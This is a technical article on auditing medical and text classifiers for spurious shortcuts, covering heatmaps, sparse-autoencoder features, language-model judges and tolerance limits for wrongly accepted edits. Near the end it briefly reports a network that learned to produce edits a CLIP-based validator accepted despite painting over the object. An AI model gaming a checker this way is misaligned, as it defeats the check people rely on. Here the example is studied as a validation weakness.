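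DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports that the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction. But they noted attributes at different rates, and DeGrave warns against using those rates to compare how strongly the classifiers rely on different attributes. Because both dermatologists trained in the same specialty, they may also overlook the same things.

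### Changing a verdict on brown spots

The dermatologists in this audit were blinded when they read the images. They decided afterwards which features were relevant, based on their own opinion and a search of the medical literature. The study therefore shows that experts can describe unexpected features, but it does not measure how often they are wrong about which ones are spurious.

The 2023 preprint reports no medical literature showing that dermatologists commonly use any of the background attributes as signs. The 2024 version makes an exception for brown spots, which can indicate sun damage. It cites a study in which melanomas had sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles did.

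An earlier study had already suggested that classifiers used sun damage around other kinds of lesion, and it found that looking for this damage helped people diagnose one of those lesions. So a feature that experts don't recognize as relevant may be a shortcut, or it may be a clinical sign they haven't learned yet. An expert who rejected the brown spots because they lie outside the mole would have removed some useful information. But a classifier might also rely on the spots too much and, for example, miss melanomas on skin with little sun exposure.

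Other attributes were hard to interpret. Some malignant versions had darker skin throughout the background, which could reflect the patient's skin tone or the lighting. The distinction matters because a classifier that counts dark skin as a sign of malignancy could treat some patients unfairly. The researchers changed the images' brightness to try to separate the two explanations, but their conclusions varied with the method they used. More expertise in dermatology would not have resolved this, because the altered images combined the two possible causes.

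The audit could also miss features that seldom appeared in the 192 photographs. Other researchers had found that an approved skin-cancer classifier relied partly on the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They discovered this by comparing its answers before and after someone drew on the skin. An audit of generated images would be unlikely to reveal this reliance if few of the photographs included ink. The redrawing network may also struggle to make large changes to shapes, so a classifier's reliance on lesion size might never appear in the pairs.

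Generated images have since become more realistic. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish altered retinal images from real ones. Realistic images lack the visible flaws that might confuse a reviewer, but the reviewer may still miss what changed or misjudge whether it matters.

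### Heatmaps during diagnosis

The dermatologists' only task, a full day's work, was to study the classifiers, but clinicians who use a model at work are mainly trying to treat a patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps would protect clinicians from a biased model in that situation.

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. For example, one biased model gave a high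 probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, so participants who saw them had evidence that the models were flawed.

| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
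|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The baseline had a confidence interval of 68.3% to 77.8%. With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have prevented some of the harm or none of it. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left a substantial part of the harm.

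Heatmaps are hard to read, which may explain much of this result. As Colin and colleagues found with photographs of foxes, highlighting a region doesn't show what about it matters. A clinician who sees colour over the edge of a lung might suspect a shortcut, or might assume the model has detected something subtle. Someone who has seen only a few heatmaps also has little idea what a sound one looks like.

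Participants had little reason to investigate the model, because they were not asked whether it was reliable or which features it used. They had to diagnose a patient, which they could do without looking closely at the heatmap. The study therefore can't show how many of them would have recognized the bias in a dedicated audit. It also can't distinguish participants who missed the irrelevant regions from those who noticed them but still let the prediction influence their answer.

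Deference to the model is another possible reason, and a little of it could be enough to explain the figures. Suppose clinicians switched to the model's answer in 15% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. If the model were always wrong, they would lose 15% of the 73% of answers they would have got right, lowering accuracy by 11 points. If it were always right, they would correct 15% of the other 27%, raising accuracy by 4 points. The real models were not always wrong or always right, but the calculation shows that bad advice can lower accuracy more than good advice raises it, even if clinicians trust both equally.

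Some physicians give models too little weight. A report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a randomized study of 227 radiologists, in which a model alone was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure. Yet access to the model's predictions did not improve their average accuracy, because they underused its advice. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical could therefore reduce both the harm from biased models and the benefit of good ones. Like the warned participants who rated dog-breed classifiers, clinicians need to be able to tell which model is faulty, not just be more suspicious in general.

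### Sparse features in scans and tissue

Researchers had applied SAEs to chest X-rays by 2024, and later studies covered other kinds of medical images. SAE features could give physicians more specific candidates to judge than a heatmap does. No published study appears to have asked radiologists or pathologists to mark such features as relevant or spurious without first telling them what the shortcut was. The medical experts mentioned earlier, who predicted when features would be active, were reading the labels of text features.

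Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. A vision-language model described each feature based on the images that activated it most. A separate run of the same model was then given those images and had to choose the right description from five. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another, compared with an average of 20 for random guessing.

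These features were the 100 in each model that the researchers' own measure rated most consistent, so the result is probably better than it would be for a typical feature. The incorrect descriptions came from randomly chosen features. A description of a brain scan is easy to reject when the images show an abdomen, and doing so is little evidence of an ability to recognize subtle differences within one organ. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step. They also excluded scans showing disease, so a radiologist could not have used their images to judge whether a feature reflected an illness or a practice of the hospital that produced the image.

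In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) selected some spurious features in pathology images without a pathologist. They had images of the same prostate tissue from two scanning set-ups, so a consistent difference between the paired images couldn't come from the cancer. They trained a simple classifier on 3,840 SAE features to tell the set-ups apart, and set the features it relied on most to zero. They then trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

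| Chance of ranking a patient who relapsed above one who did not | The two original set-ups | Four unfamiliar set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Original image model, no SAE | 68.4% | 61.4% |
| SAE, all features | 69.3% | 60.9% |
| SAE, 256 features removed | 69.6% | 61.0% |
| SAE, 3,500 features removed | 69.2% | 62.2% |

The improvements are small. On the unfamiliar set-ups, the method outperformed the original model only after removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features, and it still did worse on unusually thin slices of tissue. The 3,500 removed features are unlikely to all be purely artefacts of the scanner. Some probably combine information about the scanner with information about the cancer, or respond to tissue that looks slightly different under the two set-ups.

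Paired scans address relevance more objectively than an expert's opinion, but only for the difference between those two set-ups. They cannot show whether a feature for a certain tissue pattern is a sign of cancer or just common among patients at one hospital. Witte and colleagues suggest that pathologists could evaluate a small set of highly informative features in future. They also describe an earlier method, ProtoMIL, in which experts identify and remove features for artefacts such as ink. Ink is an easy case because a pathologist can see it and knows it isn't tissue.

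### Signs that experts cannot see

All of these methods assume a physician can perceive the feature once a tool points to it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a case where this assumption fails. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists are not known to be able to do. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

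The researchers looked for a simple explanation and found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and breast density alone scored only 0.61. The models still predicted race from images of only some parts of the body, and from images with either the fine detail or the broad shapes filtered out. A heatmap of such a model would highlight no particular spot, and a physician comparing a pair of altered images might see no difference.

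As another example, DeGrave describes models that can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which is difficult for ophthalmologists. In a follow-up study, researchers measured retinal features by hand and found several that differed between men and women. These features accounted for only part of the models' accuracy, and nobody knows whether the models use them. Some of the remaining signs might be learnable, as sun damage around a lesion was, but others might be pixel patterns too faint for anyone to perceive.

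A model that can be trained to detect race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. A hospital that records its patients' race can investigate this by comparing the model's errors between groups, even if nobody can see race in the images. But someone has to think of making that comparison, which requires anticipating that the model might use race. If a model relied on an imperceptible feature that no hospital records, such as a faint trace of a particular scanner's software, physicians could not recognize the feature or check for it by comparing groups.

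## Language models as judges, and how many wrong verdicts a repair tolerates

The dermatologists who audited skin-cancer classifiers each faced about 24 hours of work. A single sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features, and researchers have to start the review again when they train a new one. Many therefore use a language model as the judge, partly because it is cheap. The text tool *UNMASK* screened 625 candidates and tested the best ten for less than $10 in model fees.

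Most of these projects check whether the repaired model performs better. Few compare the judge's verdicts with an answer key, so most don't show how often the judge was right.

### Automated SHIFT

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the person in SHIFT with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used SHIFT to compare SAEs because SHIFT is a practical task on which a better SAE should do better.

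They again trained a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender coincided. To rank the features, they calculated each one's contribution to the classifier's answer as

I = (d · P)(ā₁ − ā₀)

where d is the feature's direction, P is the classifier's weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the feature's average activations inside and outside the class. A feature ranks highly if its direction moves the classifier's score and it is more active in one class than in the other.

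The judge then rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the feature related to gender and to profession, based on five passages that activated the feature and five words that the feature promoted. The researchers ablated the high-ranking features that the judge classed as unrelated to profession.

They also tried the "feature skyline" from the original SHIFT experiment, which uses no judge and chooses the features with a second classifier trained on gender labels.

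Either way, the score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieved:

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

The human verdicts in the original Pythia experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining, with the classifier trained on balanced biographies as the oracle.

SAEs' scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81. An SAE that did well without the judge usually did well with it, so someone who only wants to rank SAEs can skip the judge. The correlation is not evidence that the verdicts were right, because even a judge that chose at random might leave the better SAEs ahead of the worse ones.

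The direct evidence about the verdicts is modest. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the judge's instructions after reviewing the disagreements. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) then reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The judge tended to give a 0 to features that did relate to a concept. A mistaken 0 for profession is a false alarm that leads the procedure to remove a feature the classifier needs.

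*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this task as one of eight tests, which it applies to more than 200 SAEs. The test, called Spurious Correlation Removal, measures whether a small group of features captures a whole concept and whether different concepts occupy different features. Setting features to zero is a strict test because the classifier can still use gender if any feature that carries it remains. The benchmark tries groups of 5 to 500 features and focuses on groups of 20, a practical number for a person to read.

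A high score would be good for a reviewer because it means that 20 features contain most of the gender information and little about profession, so a verdict on each of them is unlikely to be half wrong. But the experimenter has to know that gender is the shortcut before the test can begin, and anyone can calculate the score from the SAE and stored activations without a judge. The test therefore measures how cleanly an SAE separates two known concepts, not whether a judge can recognize an unknown shortcut.

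### Chest drains, with and without a hint

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a judge a more demanding task. In one experiment, a classifier had to detect pneumothorax, and the shortcut was chest drains, which a radiologist had noticed in another model's errors years earlier.

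The researchers made the shortcut perfect by using 1,152 training X-rays that each showed either both a collapsed lung and a drain or neither. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the outputs of an existing X-ray model and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. They then showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays that most strongly activated each feature, with the active regions highlighted, and it rated the feature from 0 to 10.

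They ran the judge with two sets of instructions, and only one of them gave the shortcut away.

| | Told about the drains | Not told about the drains |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the problem | Every pneumothorax case in the training data also has a drain | Some cues may correlate with the label without being evidence of the disease |
| Examples of spurious cues | Drains, tubes, catheters, electrodes, image borders, positioning | Medical devices or hardware, image borders, printed text, positioning |
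| Meaning of a 10 | Certainly a tube, drain, catheter or line | Clearly spurious |
| Features rated 8 or more and kept | 24 | 38 |

The judge without the hint still had a good deal of help: the context that the study was about shortcuts in a pneumothorax classifier, and instructions that listed medical devices as spurious. A drain is a medical device, so the judge only had to identify the drain and apply the rule. Its training data may also have included this shortcut, which is a well-known example in medical AI. The experiment is closer to a blinded test than the human verdicts in SHIFT are, but it did not require the judge to distinguish signs of treatment from signs of disease without help.

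Eighteen of the judge's choices were the same under both sets of instructions. If the judge had picked its 38 features at random, about 8 of them would have been among the 24 tube features. So the judge found most of the tube features without being told to look for them. It also chose features for electrode leads, for text printed on the image and for the image's border, which a radiologist would probably also reject.

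But no radiologist rated the 120 features, and there was no answer key for them. The overlap of 18 comes from comparing a model with itself, so a mistake it makes under both sets of instructions would count as agreement. Misses and false alarms are therefore unknown. A radiologist could have rated all 120 features in 40 minutes at 20 seconds each, the pace of the clinicians who reviewed rules about intensive-care patients.

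To repair the classifier, Fel and colleagues used the condemned features to guess which X-rays showed a drain. They ranked 600 X-rays by how strongly these features responded, treated the top 40% within each diagnosis as having a drain and the bottom 40% as having none, and took the average difference between the two groups as a direction, v. They then trained the classifier with an added penalty, which in its simplest form is

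λ(w · v)²

where w is the classifier's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when moving along v leaves the classifier's score unchanged. The best results came from penalizing several directions at once, since drains vary in position and angle.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. With the judge's features, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, whether or not the judge knew about the drains. The paper shows the exact accuracies for these versions only in a chart.

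These figures support only a modest conclusion. Each test group had 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and a small lead over balanced training could be luck. The balanced classifier is also a weak baseline, because 56% is barely better than guessing between two answers.

The repair also relied partly on drain labels. The judge never saw them, but the researchers used them to assemble the 600 X-rays, which contained equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and drain, and to tune the penalty on validation images. A hospital that didn't know what the shortcut was could not do either of these things. Because the researchers did not try the same repair with all 120 features, or with 38 random ones, it is unclear how much the verdicts contributed.

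### Shortcuts written as rules

*UNMASK* also uses a language model to propose the candidates. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each with a line of code that tests whether a text contains it. One rule checks whether the second of two sentences contains "no", "never" or a similar word. A computer can run such a rule on every text in the dataset, so there is no doubt that the feature matches its description.

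The tool then narrows the list. In one dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For this dataset, repairing faulty code and merging duplicates cut the 625 proposals to 172. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data, followed by a ranking, cut those to ten.

The tool tests whether a model relies on a pattern by having GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the right answer is unchanged. The tool counts the pattern as a shortcut if the tested model's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

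BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. For example, removing negative words from the second sentence lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. The same dataset led to different shortcuts in the two models, so it is worth testing the model separately from the data.

The tenth pattern is less clear. It requires a word like "always" in the first sentence and a word like "never" in the second, and it had the strongest statistical link to its label. *UNMASK* classifies it as unused by either model, but removing it lowered BERT's probability by about 7 points, almost as much as removing negative words did. The test for this pattern had only 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negative words. With so few, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so BERT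 may well use the pattern.

The edits test whether the classifier relies on a pattern, but the model that proposed the patterns judges whether they are relevant to the label. In a second dataset, used for detecting toxic comments, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 66 percentage points, and the tool listed them as a shortcut. If the edited comments were still toxic, the classifier has a real weakness, because it misses cruelty in politer words. But insults are also part of what makes a comment toxic, and few moderators would want a classifier to ignore them. The tool filters out patterns that belong to a label's definition only if they occur in more than 90% of the label's examples.

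A person checked 100 of the edits that Qwen had accepted and found that 94 preserved the right answer. The check covered only five edits for each pattern, so it is weak evidence about the insults in particular. On a harder set of sentence pairs, chosen because people disagree about them, Qwen matched the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time.

*UNMASK* can find only what a line of code can express, which excludes a text's topic or tone. Alavi tried a looser method on images. One model captions a classifier's mistakes and its confident successes, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, dropping any that concern the object itself. Alavi tested this on five benchmarks with known shortcuts, checking the hypotheses for keywords fixed in advance. They identified the shortcut in four benchmarks under lenient matching and in two under strict matching, which mostly missed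 keywords because of plurals. Few tests have a known answer like this, though the language model's training data could have included descriptions of benchmarks as famous as Waterbirds.

The next step, an edit to test each hypothesis, produced false alarms at first. Alavi tried placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, and 10 of 30 were wrongly flagged as shortcuts when compared with minor changes such as cropping. None were flagged when compared with other placebos. Any large change to a picture can shift a classifier's score, so a test of whether the classifier relies on a feature needs a control that changes the picture just as much.

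### The limit on wrongly accepted edits

Six faulty edits in a hundred may be harmless or ruinous, depending on what else is wrong with the repair. Alavi worked this out for a repair that trains the model on edited examples. (*UNMASK* keeps its edited texts out of training, so its own errors do less damage.)

In this kind of repair, an editor changes a suspected shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, and the edited example keeps its label. A validator first decides whether the edit left the core feature, here the bird, unchanged. A *false accept* is an approved edit that changed the core feature. If the editor replaces a landbird with a waterbird and the example keeps the label "landbird", the model learns from it that the bird doesn't matter.

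The validator's mistakes in judging edits correspond to a SHIFT reviewer's mistakes in judging features. Approving an edit means judging that whatever changed is irrelevant to the label, so a false accept is like a reviewer's false alarm. A shortcut that no edit covers is like a reviewer's miss, because the model can still use it.

In the simplified model, every feature takes one of two values, one pointing to each label. The symbols are:

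- p is the probability that the core feature points to the right label in the training data.
- ρⱼ is the same probability for shortcut j, or its reliability.
- U is the set of shortcuts that no edit covers.
- δ is the share of accepted edits that are false accepts.
- λ(u) = log(u / (1 − u)) converts a probability into log odds, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log odds back into a probability.
- R_U is the sum of λ(ρⱼ) over the shortcuts in U, or their combined weight.

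Logistic regression with unlimited data gives each feature a weight equal to its log odds. False accepts make the core feature look less reliable. It now points to the given label with probability

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1)

The hardest examples are those in which every uncovered shortcut points the wrong way. The model gets them right only if the core feature outweighs all of those shortcuts together, which requires p − δ(2p − 1) > σ(R_U). Solving for δ gives the limit:

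δ* = (p − σ(R_U)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose the core feature is right 95% of the time and each shortcut 80% of the time. The odds are then 19 to 1 for the core feature and 4 to 1 for each shortcut, and the odds for several shortcuts multiply.

| Shortcuts left uncovered | Their combined odds | σ(R_U) | Limit on false accepts | Limit if the rarer class is 21% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 50% | 18% |
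| One | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 17% | 1.4% |
| Two | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 1% | No error rate is low enough |
| Three | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | No error rate is low enough | No error rate is low enough |

A 6% error rate would be acceptable in a validator if one shortcut were left uncovered, but far too high if two were. Misses and false alarms therefore compound each other, so a team that has probably overlooked some shortcuts can tolerate fewer false accepts than one that has found them all.

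The last column corrects for unequal classes by adding the log odds of the more common class to R_U. A model that can gain accuracy by favouring the more common class needs a stronger core feature to classify the rarer class correctly.

### One false accept in a thousand

The limit can fall to a single example when the training data contain no noise, meaning that the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts always point to the right label. A false accept is then the only example on which they disagree, and its label matches the shortcut. A model that has to fit every training example can fit this one by ignoring the core feature and following the shortcut. In Alavi's simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the model fitted it.

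The result holds only if at least one shortcut remains uncovered, the training set includes a correct edit whose covered shortcuts all point the opposite way, and training continues until the model fits everything. Either a penalty on large weights or one genuine example in which the uncovered shortcut points the wrong way restores some tolerance. SHIFT's biographies had no such example, but real datasets usually have a few.

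### False accepts in deep networks

Alavi then added false accepts to the training of image classifiers. In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. With all four covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as false accepts rose to 30%, without the formula's sharp threshold.

The other experiment used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with a watermark added as a second shortcut. When edits covered only the background, a 5% false-accept rate lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Covering both shortcuts made the model more tolerant of false accepts, as the theory predicts.

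The limits Alavi registered in advance, 10% with the watermark uncovered and 50% with nothing uncovered, were much too high. Only 21% of the photographs belonged to the rarer class, and correcting for this lowered the limits to 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy broke down. But the correction came after the original limits had failed, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

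The formula is therefore a better guide to what makes errors dangerous than to the exact number a repair can tolerate. It assumes that features are independent of one another given the label, but real shortcuts often occur together. It also assumes that every training example has been edited to randomize all the covered shortcuts. When Alavi edited only half the examples in a simulation, the covered shortcuts kept some weight and the model tolerated far fewer errors.

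The assumption that false accepts occur at random is especially doubtful for a model judge, which may repeat one mistake on every similar candidate. In one of Alavi's comparisons, a network learned to propose edits that a CLIP-based validator would accept. It painted over the object itself, and the validator still accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

The 17% figure also does not apply to a list of features, because a false accept adds an error to one training example, while a feature wrongly judged spurious is removed from all of them. A classifier might lose two of ten features that carry information about nursing and still perform almost as well. But if one feature carries nearly all of that information, removing it by mistake could ruin the repair.

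### Auditing a sample of verdicts

Alavi's remedy is to check a random sample of the accepted edits of each type, calculate an upper limit on the error rate, and discard any type whose limit is too high. With n edits checked and no errors found, the 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or 5.8% for a sample of 50. To show that the error rate is below the 17% in the table would take 17 checks without an error, and to show that it is below 1% would take about 300. An audit is therefore cheap when the repair has covered nearly every shortcut and expensive when it hasn't.

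In the bird experiment, one possible edit swapped the bird for one of the other class. The audit found that all 50 sampled swaps were bad and rejected them, and worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%. Without the audit, the swaps entered the training data and accuracy was 85.6%. In the cat and dog experiment, the audit made a difference of about 10 points.

These audits were easy, because an edit that swaps the bird is always wrong and the researcher knew how each picture had been made. A second set of models checked the edits produced by an image generator, and no person took part in any audit. The calculation assumes that the auditor makes no mistakes, so a second model that misses the same errors as the first would give false reassurance. An auditor can also be too strict. On the celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut, one audit rejected the edit that changed gender and kept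 an irrelevant one, and the repaired model did slightly worse than the original.

The same procedure would work for a language model that judges features. To estimate its false alarms, an expert who had not seen its ratings could review a random sample of the features it flagged as spurious. Estimating its misses requires a second random sample, from the features it passed, and that sample may have to be large. If 1% of the passed features are spurious, a sample of 100 will contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.
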